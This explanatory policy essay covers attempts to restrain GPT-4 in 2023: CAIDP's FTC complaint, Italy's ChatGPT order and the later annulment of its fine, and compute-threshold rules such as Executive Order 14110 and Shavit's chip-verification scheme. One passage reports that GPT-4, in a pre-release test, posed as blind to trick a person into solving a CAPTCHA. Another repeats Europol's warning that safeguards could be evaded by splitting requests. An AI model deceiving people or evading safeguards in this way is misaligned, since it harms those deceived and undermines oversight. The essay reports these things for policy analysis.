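Casar's ban and Amodei's waiting period would each require a new law from Congress. In the last days of March 2023, an American advocacy group and an Italian regulator each tried to stop a model that was already on the market under existing laws. On 30 March the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) asked the FTC to halt further commercial releases of GPT-4. The FTC has never publicly decided the complaint. Also on 30 March, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI shut off ChatGPT there overnight, and it stayed offline for four weeks. The regulator later fined OpenAI, but a court annulled the fine in 2026.

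### What CAIDP alleged

CAIDP's president, Marc Rotenberg, signed the open letter for a six-month pause, and the complaint quotes it at length. But in a letter dated 20 March, two days before the date on the open letter, CAIDP (2023) had already said it would ask the FTC to "hit the pause button".

The open letter was about training, whereas CAIDP's *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023) asked the FTC to stop OpenAI from releasing new commercial versions until safeguards existed. Restricting releases is closer to the work of a consumer-protection agency than restricting training. In the complaint, CAIDP conceded that the risk of human extinction lay outside the FTC's authority.

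OpenAI itself supplied most of the evidence. It had released GPT-4 with a "system card", a report on the model's risks and what the company had done about them.

| Subject | OpenAI's own account, as CAIDP quotes it | What a Section 5 case would still need |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud | GPT-4 is useful for "drafting phishing emails" | Evidence of how much fraud it adds |
| False answers | It tends to make up facts, more convincingly than earlier models | Evidence that OpenAI led users to expect better |
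| Bias | It can repeat demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups | People who lost something as a result |
| Privacy | Combined with outside data, it could help identify private individuals | Evidence that someone had used it this way, or was likely to |
| Safeguards | They are "limited and remain brittle" | Better safeguards that OpenAI could have used |

OpenAI had asked forecasters how it could avoid speeding up a race between AI companies. They suggested, among other things, delaying GPT-4 by another six months.

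CAIDP also cited a warning that Europol, the EU's police agency, had issued three days earlier. Europol said that chatbots would let criminals write phishing messages faster, more convincingly and in far greater numbers, and that users could easily get past the safeguards against malicious code by breaking a request into steps. The complaint describes an episode in which GPT-4 pretended to be blind to trick a human into helping it past a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. That happened in a test before the model's release, so it shows that GPT-4 could deceive people but not that it had injured any consumer.

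Most of the complaint is about what GPT-4 might do, but on 20 March a bug in ChatGPT had already shown some users the titles of other people's conversations.

### Did GPT-4 violate Section 5?

OpenAI's candour about its products' flaws made it easier to argue that the company had acted unfairly, but harder to argue that it had deceived users. CAIDP wanted the FTC to treat "hallucinations", the confident false answers that chatbots sometimes give, as deception. The law doesn't require intent, so a program's lack of it doesn't matter. But the FTC would have to show that OpenAI misled reasonable users about something that mattered to them, and OpenAI had warned on its website that ChatGPT sometimes gives plausible but incorrect answers.

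The FTC could reply that few people read such warnings and that a caveat on one page doesn't correct a misleading impression created elsewhere. To make that argument, it would need to know what OpenAI's marketing had led people to expect, and the complaint contains little about that.

The complaint could have made a more ordinary case about advertising. OpenAI had promoted GPT-4's results in professional exams, and Narayanan and Kapoor, the Princeton critics of the pause letter, suspected that OpenAI had tested the model on questions that were in its training data. A company needs a reasonable basis for claims about how well its product works. But CAIDP mentions the point only briefly, and a win would probably have made OpenAI correct its claims without affecting the release of new models.

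Unfair conduct under the statute includes conduct "likely" to cause substantial injury, so the FTC does not have to wait for victims. The system card shows that OpenAI foresaw phishing, but not how much more of it GPT-4 would cause, and criminals could already write such emails themselves or use older models. A user can avoid injury by checking an answer before relying on it, but someone who receives a phishing email never chose to deal with GPT-4. The unfairness argument is therefore stronger for fraud victims than for OpenAI's customers.

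The complaint still had two major weaknesses. It barely discussed GPT-4's benefits, which the FTC would have to weigh against the injuries, and it didn't explain why OpenAI should be held responsible for someone else's fraud. The means and instrumentalities doctrine might have provided that explanation, but CAIDP didn't invoke it.

CAIDP relied on principles such as the OECD's guidelines for trustworthy AI, which the United States had endorsed. It called them "established public policies", a phrase from the FTC Act. The Act lets the FTC treat such policies as evidence of unfairness but not as the primary basis for its decision, a limit the complaint quotes in a footnote. Breaking an OECD principle could therefore only add support to a case about injury to consumers.

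### What the FTC could have ordered

Even if all the commissioners had agreed with CAIDP, they could not have taken GPT-4 off the market that week on their own authority. The FTC has four main ways to proceed:

1. **Investigate.** It can demand documents and written answers. If a company refuses, the FTC must ask a federal court to enforce the demand. FTC's *Litigation Status Report June 2026* (2026) lists only one such enforcement case among 142 pieces of litigation, so most companies probably comply or negotiate.
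2. **Bring an administrative case.** The commissioners need "reason to believe" that a company has broken the law. They can order it to stop only at the end of the agency's in-house proceedings, which can take years.
3. **Ask a federal judge for an injunction.** Even after *AMG*, Section 13(b) lets a judge stop the conduct while the administrative case goes on.
4. **Settle.** A company can accept restrictions that the FTC would have struggled to win in court.

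An injunction was the only quick way to force OpenAI to stop. Section 13(b) applies to a company that "is violating, or is about to violate" the law, so in principle the FTC can act before a product goes on sale. But it must persuade a judge that it is likely to win and that an injunction would serve the public interest. This is fairly easy with an outright scam, since the victims' money has gone and there is no honest business to protect. The judge in a GPT-4 case would have had to weigh predicted injuries against the fact that many people were using the product harmlessly. No US law required OpenAI to prove that a chatbot was safe before selling it, as a drug company must do with a medicine.

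The FTC had made companies destroy AI models before. CAIDP's website describes two settlements, one in 2021 with the developer of a photo app and one in 2022 over children's data, that required the companies to delete algorithms as well as the data behind them. These are the closest precedents for removing GPT-4, but they concerned data that the companies had allegedly obtained or kept improperly, and both companies agreed to the terms.

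CAIDP also asked for an independent assessment of GPT-4. FTC settlements often require such assessments, so there was precedent for ordering one once the agency had established a violation. An order to comply with the FTC's AI guidance, which CAIDP also requested, would have been harder to defend in court. The guidance asks for AI that is "transparent, explainable, fair, and empirically sound", and in 2018 an appeals court threw out an FTC order requiring LabMD, a medical laboratory, to run a "reasonable" data-security programme, because the order was too vague to enforce. CAIDP also wanted a rule setting baseline standards for generative AI. This would probably have been slow, since even the uncontroversial impersonation rule took more than two years.

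### The FTC investigates OpenAI

CAIDP complained that the FTC had not acknowledged its filing, and on 10 July 2023 submitted a supplement with new evidence. Three days later, the *Washington Post* reported that the FTC had sent OpenAI a civil investigative demand, a compulsory request for information. According to Akin Gump's *Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Opens Investigation into OpenAI* (2023), the agency wanted to know whether OpenAI had used unfair or deceptive privacy or security practices, or deceptive practices that put consumers at risk of harm, "including reputational harm". Fortune's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI probed by FTC over whether it violated consumer protection* (2023) mentions OpenAI's scraping of public data.

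CAIDP presented the FTC's demand as the investigation it had requested. The March complaint may well have helped, but the FTC is unlikely to have prepared the demand in the three days after the supplement arrived. The demand's stated subject was also narrower than CAIDP's, covering privacy, security and false statements about people, with no mention of phishing or scams.

The FTC asked OpenAI for some of the evidence that the complaint lacked. Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Investigates Possible ChatGPT Harms* reports that the agency requested all of OpenAI's advertisements and public statements about accuracy, everything it had told people about risks, and its research into how well consumers understood its products. With those documents, the FTC could compare what OpenAI knew with what it told customers. But the request did not bar OpenAI from selling its products, and the company went on releasing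 models. In November, CAIDP filed a second, 37-page supplement urging the FTC to finish the investigation and order safeguards.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), the group that later asked the FTC to regulate advertising platforms, filed its own complaint on 29 October 2024. EPIC's *Complaint and Request for Investigation, Injunction, and Other Relief* (2024) did invoke the means and instrumentalities doctrine, accusing OpenAI of supplying other companies with the means for unfair and deceptive practices. Those companies build OpenAI's models into their own products or offer customised chatbots through its online store. EPIC asked the FTC to seek an injunction, tighter consent rules, ongoing testing and the deletion of biased or improperly obtained data and models.

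This fit fraud better than CAIDP's theory did, and the FTC had used the doctrine against Rytr a month earlier. But the timing was bad, because Trump won the presidency a week later and in January 2025 revoked Biden's executive order on AI, one of the documents EPIC had cited as established public policy.

The FTC does not appear to have brought a case against OpenAI over either complaint or announced the end of its investigation. Trump's AI Action Plan, which led the agency to cancel the Rytr order, also directed it to review investigations begun under Biden. In September 2025 the FTC ordered OpenAI and six other companies to answer questions about companion chatbots, but that was a separate study, largely about children. OpenAI had removed GPT-4 from ChatGPT that April, while the complaint about the model was apparently still unresolved.

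On 1 June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, accusing them of knowingly releasing ChatGPT and marketing it aggressively, including to children, while concealing serious risks. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI hit with sweeping probe from massive coalition of 42 US state* (2026) reports the suit and a subpoena from 42 attorneys general later that month. OpenAI pointed to its protections for younger users, including age prediction and parental tools (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm as its IPO*). Florida's allegation of concealment distinguishes its case from CAIDP's, which relied on risks that OpenAI had published. If Florida can prove concealment, the warnings on OpenAI's website will be a much weaker defence.

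### Italy's emergency order

The Italian regulator, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali (Garante), could act without asking a judge. It enforces the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data. The GDPR requires an organisation to have a legal ground, such as consent, before it collects or uses information about an identifiable person, and to tell that person what it is doing.

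News of the ChatGPT bug prompted the Garante to investigate. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out its four objections:

- OpenAI had not properly informed the people whose data it collected.
- It had no proper legal ground for using personal data to train its models.
- ChatGPT gave out inaccurate information about people.
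- OpenAI did not check users' ages, though its terms excluded children under 13.

Article 58 of the GDPR lets a national authority restrict or ban the processing of personal data, temporarily or permanently. The Garante's president signed the order alone because of the urgency, and it took effect as soon as OpenAI received it. The other members ratified it on 8 April. OpenAI cut off Italian users itself, as L'Unione Sarda's *ChatGpt is unreachable* reported, because it could hardly run the chatbot without processing their data. The Garante did not tell internet providers to block the site.

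The Garante could move this fast partly because it did not have to prove that anyone had suffered a loss. Failing to provide a privacy notice is itself a breach of the GDPR, and anyone could check OpenAI's website for one. Under the GDPR, a company must also show that it has a legal ground for processing personal data, whereas the FTC would have had to show that OpenAI's conduct was unfair or deceptive. OpenAI had no recognised base in the EU, so no other country's regulator had priority over the Garante in the case.

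It is less clear whether the order needed to be so sudden. ChatGPT had lacked the notice and the age check for four months, and OpenAI had already fixed the bug. The Garante later estimated that the leak could have affected 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users. One argument for the order is that OpenAI responded quickly, asking for a meeting within days and speaking to the Garante by video on 5 April. In the United States, CAIDP was still waiting for its complaint to be acknowledged.

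### The conditions for ChatGPT's return

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023) set nine conditions. OpenAI had to meet seven by 30 April to get the order suspended, and the other two later. The table combines conditions on the same subject.

| What the Garante required | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| A notice explaining how it used personal data for training, visible before sign-up | 30 April | Published one and linked to it on the home, login and sign-up pages |
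| A way for users and non-users to object to the use of their data | 30 April | Offered online forms |
| Correction of false personal data, or deletion if correction was impossible | 30 April | Took requests, but said it was still researching correction |
| A legal ground for training on users' data other than its contract with them | 30 April | Chose "legitimate interest", which does not require consent |
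| An age check based on what users declared | 30 April | Blocked under-13s, and asked teenagers to confirm a parent's consent |
| Real age verification | Plan by 31 May, in use by 30 September | Proposed checks by an outside company, Yoti, using identity documents or selfies |
| An information campaign agreed with the Garante | 15 May | Placed newspaper notices and an interview without that agreement |

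ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April, according to ANSA's *ChatGPT available in Italy again* (2023). Privacy Laws & Business' *Italy's Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI also made its opt-out form available to users across Europe.

The model hardly changed, and OpenAI did not have to retrain it without Italians' data. OpenAI also could not promise to correct a false statement about somebody, since a language model doesn't keep a separate record for each person that an engineer could edit. A ten-year-old could get past the first age check by typing in an earlier birth date. The Garante obtained better information and more choice for the public. These were worthwhile gains, but they fell far short of the independent assessment of GPT-4 that CAIDP wanted.

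### The €15 million fine and the Rome judgment

The investigation continued after ChatGPT came back. In December 2024 the Garante announced that it had fined OpenAI €15 million ($15.6 million, according to ABC News' *Italy's privacy watchdog fines OpenAI for ChatGPT's violations in collecting users personal*) and ordered the company to run a six-month information campaign.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) shows how it reached that sum, about 1.6% of OpenAI's worldwide revenue in 2023. The Garante fined OpenAI €9 million for poor information, the missing legal ground and the lack of age checks. It added €5.68 million for the mishandled publicity campaign of May 2023, nearly 18 times the €320,000 for failing to report the data leak to the Garante. The gap may reflect that the campaign was a condition of ChatGPT's return, while the leak was small and OpenAI had reported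 it to another regulator, though one without jurisdiction.

The Garante found that OpenAI could not prove it had identified a legal ground for training on public data before it started. It did not hold that such training is always illegal. OpenAI argued that it was a research organisation that had not expected to run a hugely popular consumer service. The Garante answered that a company must comply before it processes people's data, and can't wait to see whether the product succeeds. This requirement comes closer than anything else in either case to CAIDP's demand for checks before release.

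OpenAI challenged the fine, and in March 2025 a Rome court suspended it on condition that the company provide a guarantee for the full amount. On 18 March 2026 the court annulled the whole decision. The court based its judgment, Tribunale di Roma (2026), entirely on which country's regulator had the right to decide.

Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country of a company's main EU office normally leads on cross-border data processing. OpenAI set up an Irish subsidiary on 24 March 2023, six days before the emergency order, and the Irish authority recognised it as OpenAI's European base on 15 February 2024. The Garante had sent OpenAI its formal charges 20 days earlier and did not decide the case until November.

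The Garante argued that it could still punish violations that had ended before February 2024. It had sent the Irish regulator only the continuing ones, such as the inaccuracy of ChatGPT's answers. The court disagreed, relying on a 2019 opinion from the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together. Under that opinion, a pending case moves to the new lead regulator unless the original regulator has already made its final decision. The opinion says it is "mainly" about continuing violations, and the judge pointed out that "mainly" does not mean "only". Under the Garante's approach, a court would also have to examine each violation in detail before knowing whether the regulator could rule on it.

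The judge's reading of the opinion seems right, though the result is uncomfortable. The fine concerned conduct before OpenAI had a recognised European base, and getting one during the case gave the company a different regulator. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* (2026) sees a structural weakness in European enforcement. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* (2026) advises companies to treat their choice of country, and how quickly they get recognition there, as a "strategic lever". However, a company operating across the EU has a fair interest in dealing with one regulator, and other national authorities had already handed their OpenAI files to Ireland.

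The court did not consider OpenAI's nine other objections, so nobody has ruled on whether the Garante was right about ChatGPT. ADVANT Nctm expects the Irish authority to take up the allegations, but the authority does not appear to have announced a decision on them.

The court annulled the fine but not the 2023 emergency order. It also noted that any national regulator may still take urgent provisional measures to protect people's rights. Under the GDPR, these can last up to three months, three times as long as ChatGPT was offline in Italy. A regulator could therefore impose a similar block today on a company based in Ireland, but the Irish authority would normally make the final decision.

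### How much did either action have to do with fraud?

Fraud was a small part of CAIDP's complaint and no part of the Italian order. The Garante's objections were about privacy, accuracy and children. The leak exposed some subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their payment cards, which might have made it a little easier for a scammer to pose as OpenAI's billing department.

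The remedies would not have hindered scammers much either. Like the six-month pause, a halt to new versions of GPT-4 would have left criminals with the tools they already had. A scammer in Italy could bypass the block by connecting through another country, and a scammer abroad could still write to Italians in fluent Italian using ChatGPT. Ruth's caller did not need GPT-4 or ChatGPT, because he cloned Daniel's voice with another company's service.

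The GDPR could do more against that company than it did against fraud through ChatGPT. A recording of an identifiable person's voice is personal data, and a service that copies it without a legal ground breaks the same rule that the Garante accused OpenAI of breaking. In October 2025 the Garante used its emergency power against Clothoff, an app that makes fake nude images from photographs of real people. If Daniel lived in Milan and a cloning service sold to Italian customers without checking for consent, the Garante could probably restrict that service too, without proving that the company knew about any particular fraud. The FTC has no equivalent power, and the supplier provision it dropped from the impersonation rule would have applied only to suppliers that knew or had reason to know of the impersonation. An Italian order would not stop a scammer who ran a cloning model on his own computer.

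## Limits on computing power and the October 2023 executive order

CAIDP and the Garante tried to restrict a model after its release. A rule based on training compute can apply earlier, because a developer can estimate before training starts how many operations it will need. In October 2023, President Biden adopted such a rule in Executive Order 14110, which made companies report to the government on models that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Some campaigners wanted governments to ban training above a much lower limit.

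### Why regulators count operations

Regulators can use training compute as a rough substitute for how dangerous a model is, which nobody can measure before the model exists. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's predictions improve as developers use more computation to train it. Better predictions usually bring better performance on practical tasks, and a more capable model can do more harm if someone misuses it.

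Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, also point to practical advantages. Companies plan their largest training runs carefully because they cost millions of dollars, so they already have the compute figure a regulator would want. A cloud company that rents out the chips can check that figure without seeing the developer's data or code. Few organisations can afford such runs, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies.

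But compute predicts a model's capability imperfectly, and danger also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They would use a compute threshold only to choose which models regulators examine, and then test those models to decide what safeguards each one needs.

### From parameters to chips

A common estimate of training compute is:

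FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Training it therefore took about 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, lists almost the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³. The Chinchilla of the title is a DeepMind model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. At that ratio, 10²⁶ FLOP could train a model with about 910 billion parameters on 18 trillion tokens.

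Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023, can perform at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second. During training, chips are idle some of the time until data arrives, so 4 × 10¹⁴ is a more realistic speed. At that speed, 30,000 chips together perform 1.2 × 10¹⁹ operations a second and take about 96 days to reach 10²⁶ operations. The run would cost about $125 million at the $1.80 an hour that Heim and Koessler assume for renting an H100. Their estimate for 10²⁶ operations is $70 million, which implies that the chips run closer to full speed.

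Training a voice-cloning model takes far less computing power than the order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. In January 2023 Microsoft researchers described VALL-E, a model trained on 16 Nvidia V100 chips that copies a voice from a three-second recording. According to Heim and Koessler, an A100, a faster chip than the V100, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. Even 16 A100s running for a year would perform only about 1.6 × 10²³ operations, or about one six-hundredth of the threshold. The service that copied Daniel's voice for Ruth's caller would almost certainly have been far below the threshold too.

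### Shavit's plan for checking a limit

In March 2023, the month of the pause letter, Yonadav Shavit, then at Harvard, published a detailed scheme for verifying limits on training. It has five steps:

1. Governments track every specialised AI chip from the factory to its owner, and keep a directory of who owns which. In 2023 fewer than two dozen factories in the world could make chips advanced enough.
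2. At random moments, built-in software on each chip copies the part of the model in its memory and computes a hash, a short code that works as a fingerprint of the copy. If the moments were predictable, a developer could swap in a harmless model just beforehand.
3. The developer keeps a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model.
4. Inspectors choose chips at random, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the stored fingerprints.
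5. The developer produces the transcript that matches each fingerprint. On a computer that both sides trust, inspectors rerun short stretches of the training to confirm that the transcript is genuine. They can then see whether the run broke the rules.

Inspectors can check a random sample of chips rather than every one. Suppose the world has ten million H100s, and a developer secretly performs 1.27 × 10²⁶ operations beyond the limit in 30 days. Even at full speed, that takes about 49,000 chips, or 0.49% of the total. If each chip stores a fingerprint every ten days on average, about 95% of those chips will hold at least one fingerprint after 30 days. A chip picked at random therefore has roughly a 0.47% chance of exposing the run.

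The chance of missing the run after inspecting *n* chips is (1 − 0.0047)ⁿ. That falls to 10% when *n* is about 490, so inspectors need to examine about 490 chips a month, or 6,000 a year, to have a 90% chance of catching it. For a run the size of GPT-3's, the same calculation gives about 2.4 million inspections a year, so the scheme is practical only for very large runs.

Shavit also estimates that about 232 inspectors, each checking 1,000 chips a year, could catch a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world, assuming chips three times as fast as the H100. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

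A fingerprint taken before a training run reaches the limit does not prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped there. Shavit's guarantee therefore covers only runs that reach about twice the limit. A government could compensate by setting its official limit at half the level that worries it.

The last step is the hardest. Other researchers had already found ways to fool earlier methods of checking transcripts, and a government might spend more on faking a transcript than on the training itself. The chips are also used for other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, which the built-in software can't reliably tell apart from AI training. Some chips would have to be exempt, and companies had already bought hundreds of thousands without the necessary security features.

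Shavit presents the scheme as a set of problems to solve, and nobody could have solved them and replaced enough chips within a six-month pause. The scheme was still a serious answer to the claim that a limit on training could never be enforced.

The scheme leaves out home computers because Shavit thought monitoring them would be unacceptable. It also can't stop anyone from copying a model once it exists.

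### A global cap at 10²⁴

In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) asked governments to impose a worldwide limit on computing power, with two thresholds. Both worked for Control AI, a group that campaigns against extinction risk from AI, and they wrote for officials about to attend the Bletchley summit.

Above the lower threshold, the "danger threshold", a company would have to convince a regulator that the risk of extinction was acceptably low before training a model. Above the higher one, the "moratorium threshold", only a new international laboratory, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC), could train models. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual work.

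Miotti and Wasil suggested an initial moratorium threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. The 30,000 chips in the earlier example could perform that many operations in less than a day. Training Google's PaLM had already taken 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 2022, and outside estimates put GPT-4 at about 2 × 10²⁵, or 20 times the cap. The plan was therefore much stricter than the pause letter, which would have let companies train models up to GPT-4's level.

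Governments would also build a "kill switch", a way to order companies and cloud providers to stop a training run or withdraw a model. They would practise using it, for example by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. The United States or Britain would impose a cap first. Other countries would receive a draft treaty six months after the summit, and most of the major AI powers would sign it within a year. Countries that refused might lose access to advanced chips.

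Miotti and Wasil compare the danger threshold with nuclear safety, where a company must show that a reactor meets a numerical risk target before it operates. Engineers can estimate how often a pump or valve fails, but Miotti and Wasil concede that AI experts do not know how to show that a powerful model is safe. The danger threshold would therefore work as a second ban until someone found a method. That is a more drastic policy than their description of a regulated middle tier suggests, though readers who share their fears may welcome it.

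They also give little reason for choosing 10²⁴. They point to GPT-4's exam results and to predictions that human-level AI could arrive within a few years. These may be reasons to set a limit soon, but they do not show how much computing power makes a model dangerous.

### Why the right number keeps changing

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. If the number needed halves every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take about 3 × 10²⁴ in five years. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) notes that leading labs have already trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier models needed.

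More efficient training is a bigger problem for a cap than for a reporting rule. A cap is meant to keep a dangerous ability out of reach, so it has to fall as training becomes more efficient, and Miotti and Wasil accept that MAGIC would have to keep revising it. A reporting rule can work by covering the strongest models of the day, whose training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, according to Heim and Koessler.

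Some changes could justify raising the threshold. As computing power gets cheaper, a fixed threshold gradually covers smaller companies. Regulators may also learn that models just above it are harmless.

A compute threshold can also miss capability gained after the main training run. Developers improve a finished model by fine-tuning it (training it further on selected examples) and by other methods. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute. Yet fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the number of operations. A developer could train a model with 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, improve it with little extra compute, and make it as capable as a model above the 10²⁶ threshold.

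Heim and Koessler recommend counting only the main run and testing the improved model separately. They also think it impractical to recount every time another company fine-tunes a model. However, the 1% figure is from 2024, and developers have since put much more computation into reinforcement learning, so a rule that counts only the main run now leaves out more computation.

A general threshold can also miss a dangerous specialised model. Biden's order tried to deal with this by setting a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological data.

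### What Executive Order 14110 required

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023. According to the official text, Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), the Secretary of Commerce had 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models". These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security, the economy or public health, for example by helping amateurs make biological weapons. Until the secretary set more precise criteria, the duty applied above these levels:

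| What a company had | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10²³ operations in training |
| A group of linked chips in one data centre | Capacity of 10²⁰ operations a second |

The third threshold equals the computing power of about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at full speed. Companies had to report the location and total computing power of any cluster above it.

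A developer above the first or second threshold had to report its training plans, who held the finished model's parameters, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which people try to make a model behave dangerously. Until the government issued guidance on testing, a company had to report results only if it had run relevant tests.

The order did not require anyone to get permission to develop or release a model. If a company had told the Commerce Department that its model had helped testers plan a biological attack, the order would not have stopped the company from releasing the model the next day. But the government would have known about the danger and could have pressed the company to wait, warned other agencies or asked Congress for new powers.

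Biden's decision to require reports owed a lot to the law he relied on, the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president direct industry for national defence and collect information about it. The act was a plausible basis for asking who was training powerful models. It was less suited to demanding safety tests of commercial chatbots, though the order linked them to biological weapons and cyberattacks. It would have been a very weak basis for a general licensing system, which Biden would probably have needed Congress to create.

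The Commerce Department proposed in September 2024 to collect the reports every quarter, but it had not finished that rule when Biden left office.

The order also directed the department to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who used their computers to train large models that might help with cyberattacks. These rules resemble the first step of Shavit's scheme, except that they would track who rented the chips instead of who owned them.

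### Watermarks and fraud in the order

The order defined watermarking as embedding information that is typically hard to remove in AI output, so that people can check where the output came from. The Commerce Department had 240 days to report on ways of marking and detecting synthetic media, and another 180 to issue guidance. The White House budget office then had 180 days to tell federal agencies how to label their own content. If both had used all their time, the last step would have come in June 2025, five months after the order was revoked.

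None of this required private companies to watermark anything. An agency's label might help someone check whether a video from the tax office was genuine, but it would not have helped Ruth.

The order lists fraud first among the harms of irresponsible AI use and says the government will enforce existing consumer-protection laws. But it only "encouraged" independent agencies to consider using their full powers against fraud, writing new rules, and clarifying that businesses must check the AI services they buy. The FTC and the CFPB could already do these things. Presidents had traditionally avoided giving independent agencies direct orders, which probably explains the wording.

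In the passage of the order closest to Ruth's case, Biden asked the FCC to consider acting against robocalls that AI makes worse, and using AI to block them. The FCC opened an inquiry into those questions 17 days later, though it may well have been preparing it already, and ruled on AI voices in February 2024. The ruling was based on the 1991 telephone law, so it remained in force after Biden's order was revoked.

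### The companies' promises of July 2023

Before the order, the White House had relied on voluntary commitments from AI companies. Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, made these commitments on 21 July 2023, and eight more joined them in September. They promised to test models inside and outside the company before release, protect their models' parameters from theft, and publish what their models could and could not do. They also agreed to develop watermarks or similar systems for AI-made audio and images.

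The commitments that concerned particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, with GPT-4 as one of the benchmarks. This standard was vague in the same way as the pause letter's "more powerful than GPT-4". The order's threshold of 10²⁶ operations was much clearer, though it also excluded every existing model.

A company that publicly promises to test its models and then does not may be deceiving its customers, and the FTC could sue it under Section 5 if the promise mattered to them. But each company could decide under the commitments how much testing was enough, so it would have been hard to prove that one had broken its promise. ElevenLabs and the other specialist voice-cloning companies were not among the 15 companies that made the commitments.

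Miotti and Wasil argued against relying on company promises at all. They mainly criticized the "responsible scaling policy", under which a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and adds safeguards as those abilities appear. Anthropic published one in September 2023. Miotti and Wasil objected that companies with such policies treat a model as safe until a test shows otherwise, though nobody has a complete list of dangers to test for. They also pointed out that a company could abandon its policy if it thought a rival was behaving recklessly.

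The second point is strong, because a company will be most tempted to drop its safeguards when it faces competition. The claim that companies did not have to specify whether they would pause went too far, since Anthropic's policy committed it to pausing training if its safety measures fell behind its models. The public would still have had to rely on Anthropic to judge when that had happened.

### The Bletchley summit

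Two days after Biden signed the order, governments met at Bletchley Park in England. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. It warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and mentioned the risk of deceptive content. The declaration set no limit on training and placed no requirements on companies.

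Miotti and Wasil had said before the summit that an "adequate" result would require governments to acknowledge the risk of extinction and agree in principle to limit the growth of AI systems. The declaration did not go that far, so the summit was "insufficient" by their standard. That standard is demanding for a first meeting. Getting China and the United States to sign a common statement about catastrophic risk was an achievement, even if the statement was easy to sign.

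The summit's practical results were plans for testing. Britain and the United States each announced an AI Safety Institute to examine advanced models, and several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release. Another summit took place in Seoul in May 2024, around the time Miotti and Wasil had wanted countries to receive a draft treaty. Companies made more voluntary commitments there, but governments did not adopt a cap on computing power.

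In February 2025 the British government renamed its institute the AI Security Institute and said that its work would cover the use of AI in crimes such as fraud. The institute can study how scammers use models of any size, but it can't order a company to change its model.

### Revocation, and the laws that kept 10²⁶

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to a note in the U.S. Code (*15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*). Another White House order that month told officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked one. The reporting duty ended less than a year after the Commerce Department's deadline for imposing it, and the president could end it alone because Congress had never put it into law.

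States then passed their own laws. California's governor signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, and its main duties have applied since 1 January 2026, according to The National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026). Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. California therefore did not follow Heim and Koessler's advice to count only the main training run.

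New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025. The original version used the same figure and also covered some smaller models that learn from a large one's output, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *TFAIA RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2025). That provision was aimed at a loophole, since such training can cheaply give a smaller model much of an expensive model's ability. An amendment signed in March 2026 brought New York's law largely into line with California's, as IAPP's *The new frontier* reports. Illinois has since passed a frontier law too. All three laws deal with transparency, safety plans and incident reports, according to American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Like Biden's order, they do not make companies wait for a licence.

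South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) explains that developers of systems at or above 10²⁶ FLOP may have to manage risks throughout a system's life and protect its users. The Asia Business Daily traces the Korean threshold to a US national security memorandum, probably the one that Biden's order commissioned. The EU's AI Act uses a lower threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

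| Rule or proposal | Threshold in FLOP | What it means for a developer above it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti and Wasil's cap | 10²⁴ | No training outside MAGIC | Not adopted |
| Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ | Reports to the government | Revoked |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶, including later training | Published safety plans and incident reports | In force |
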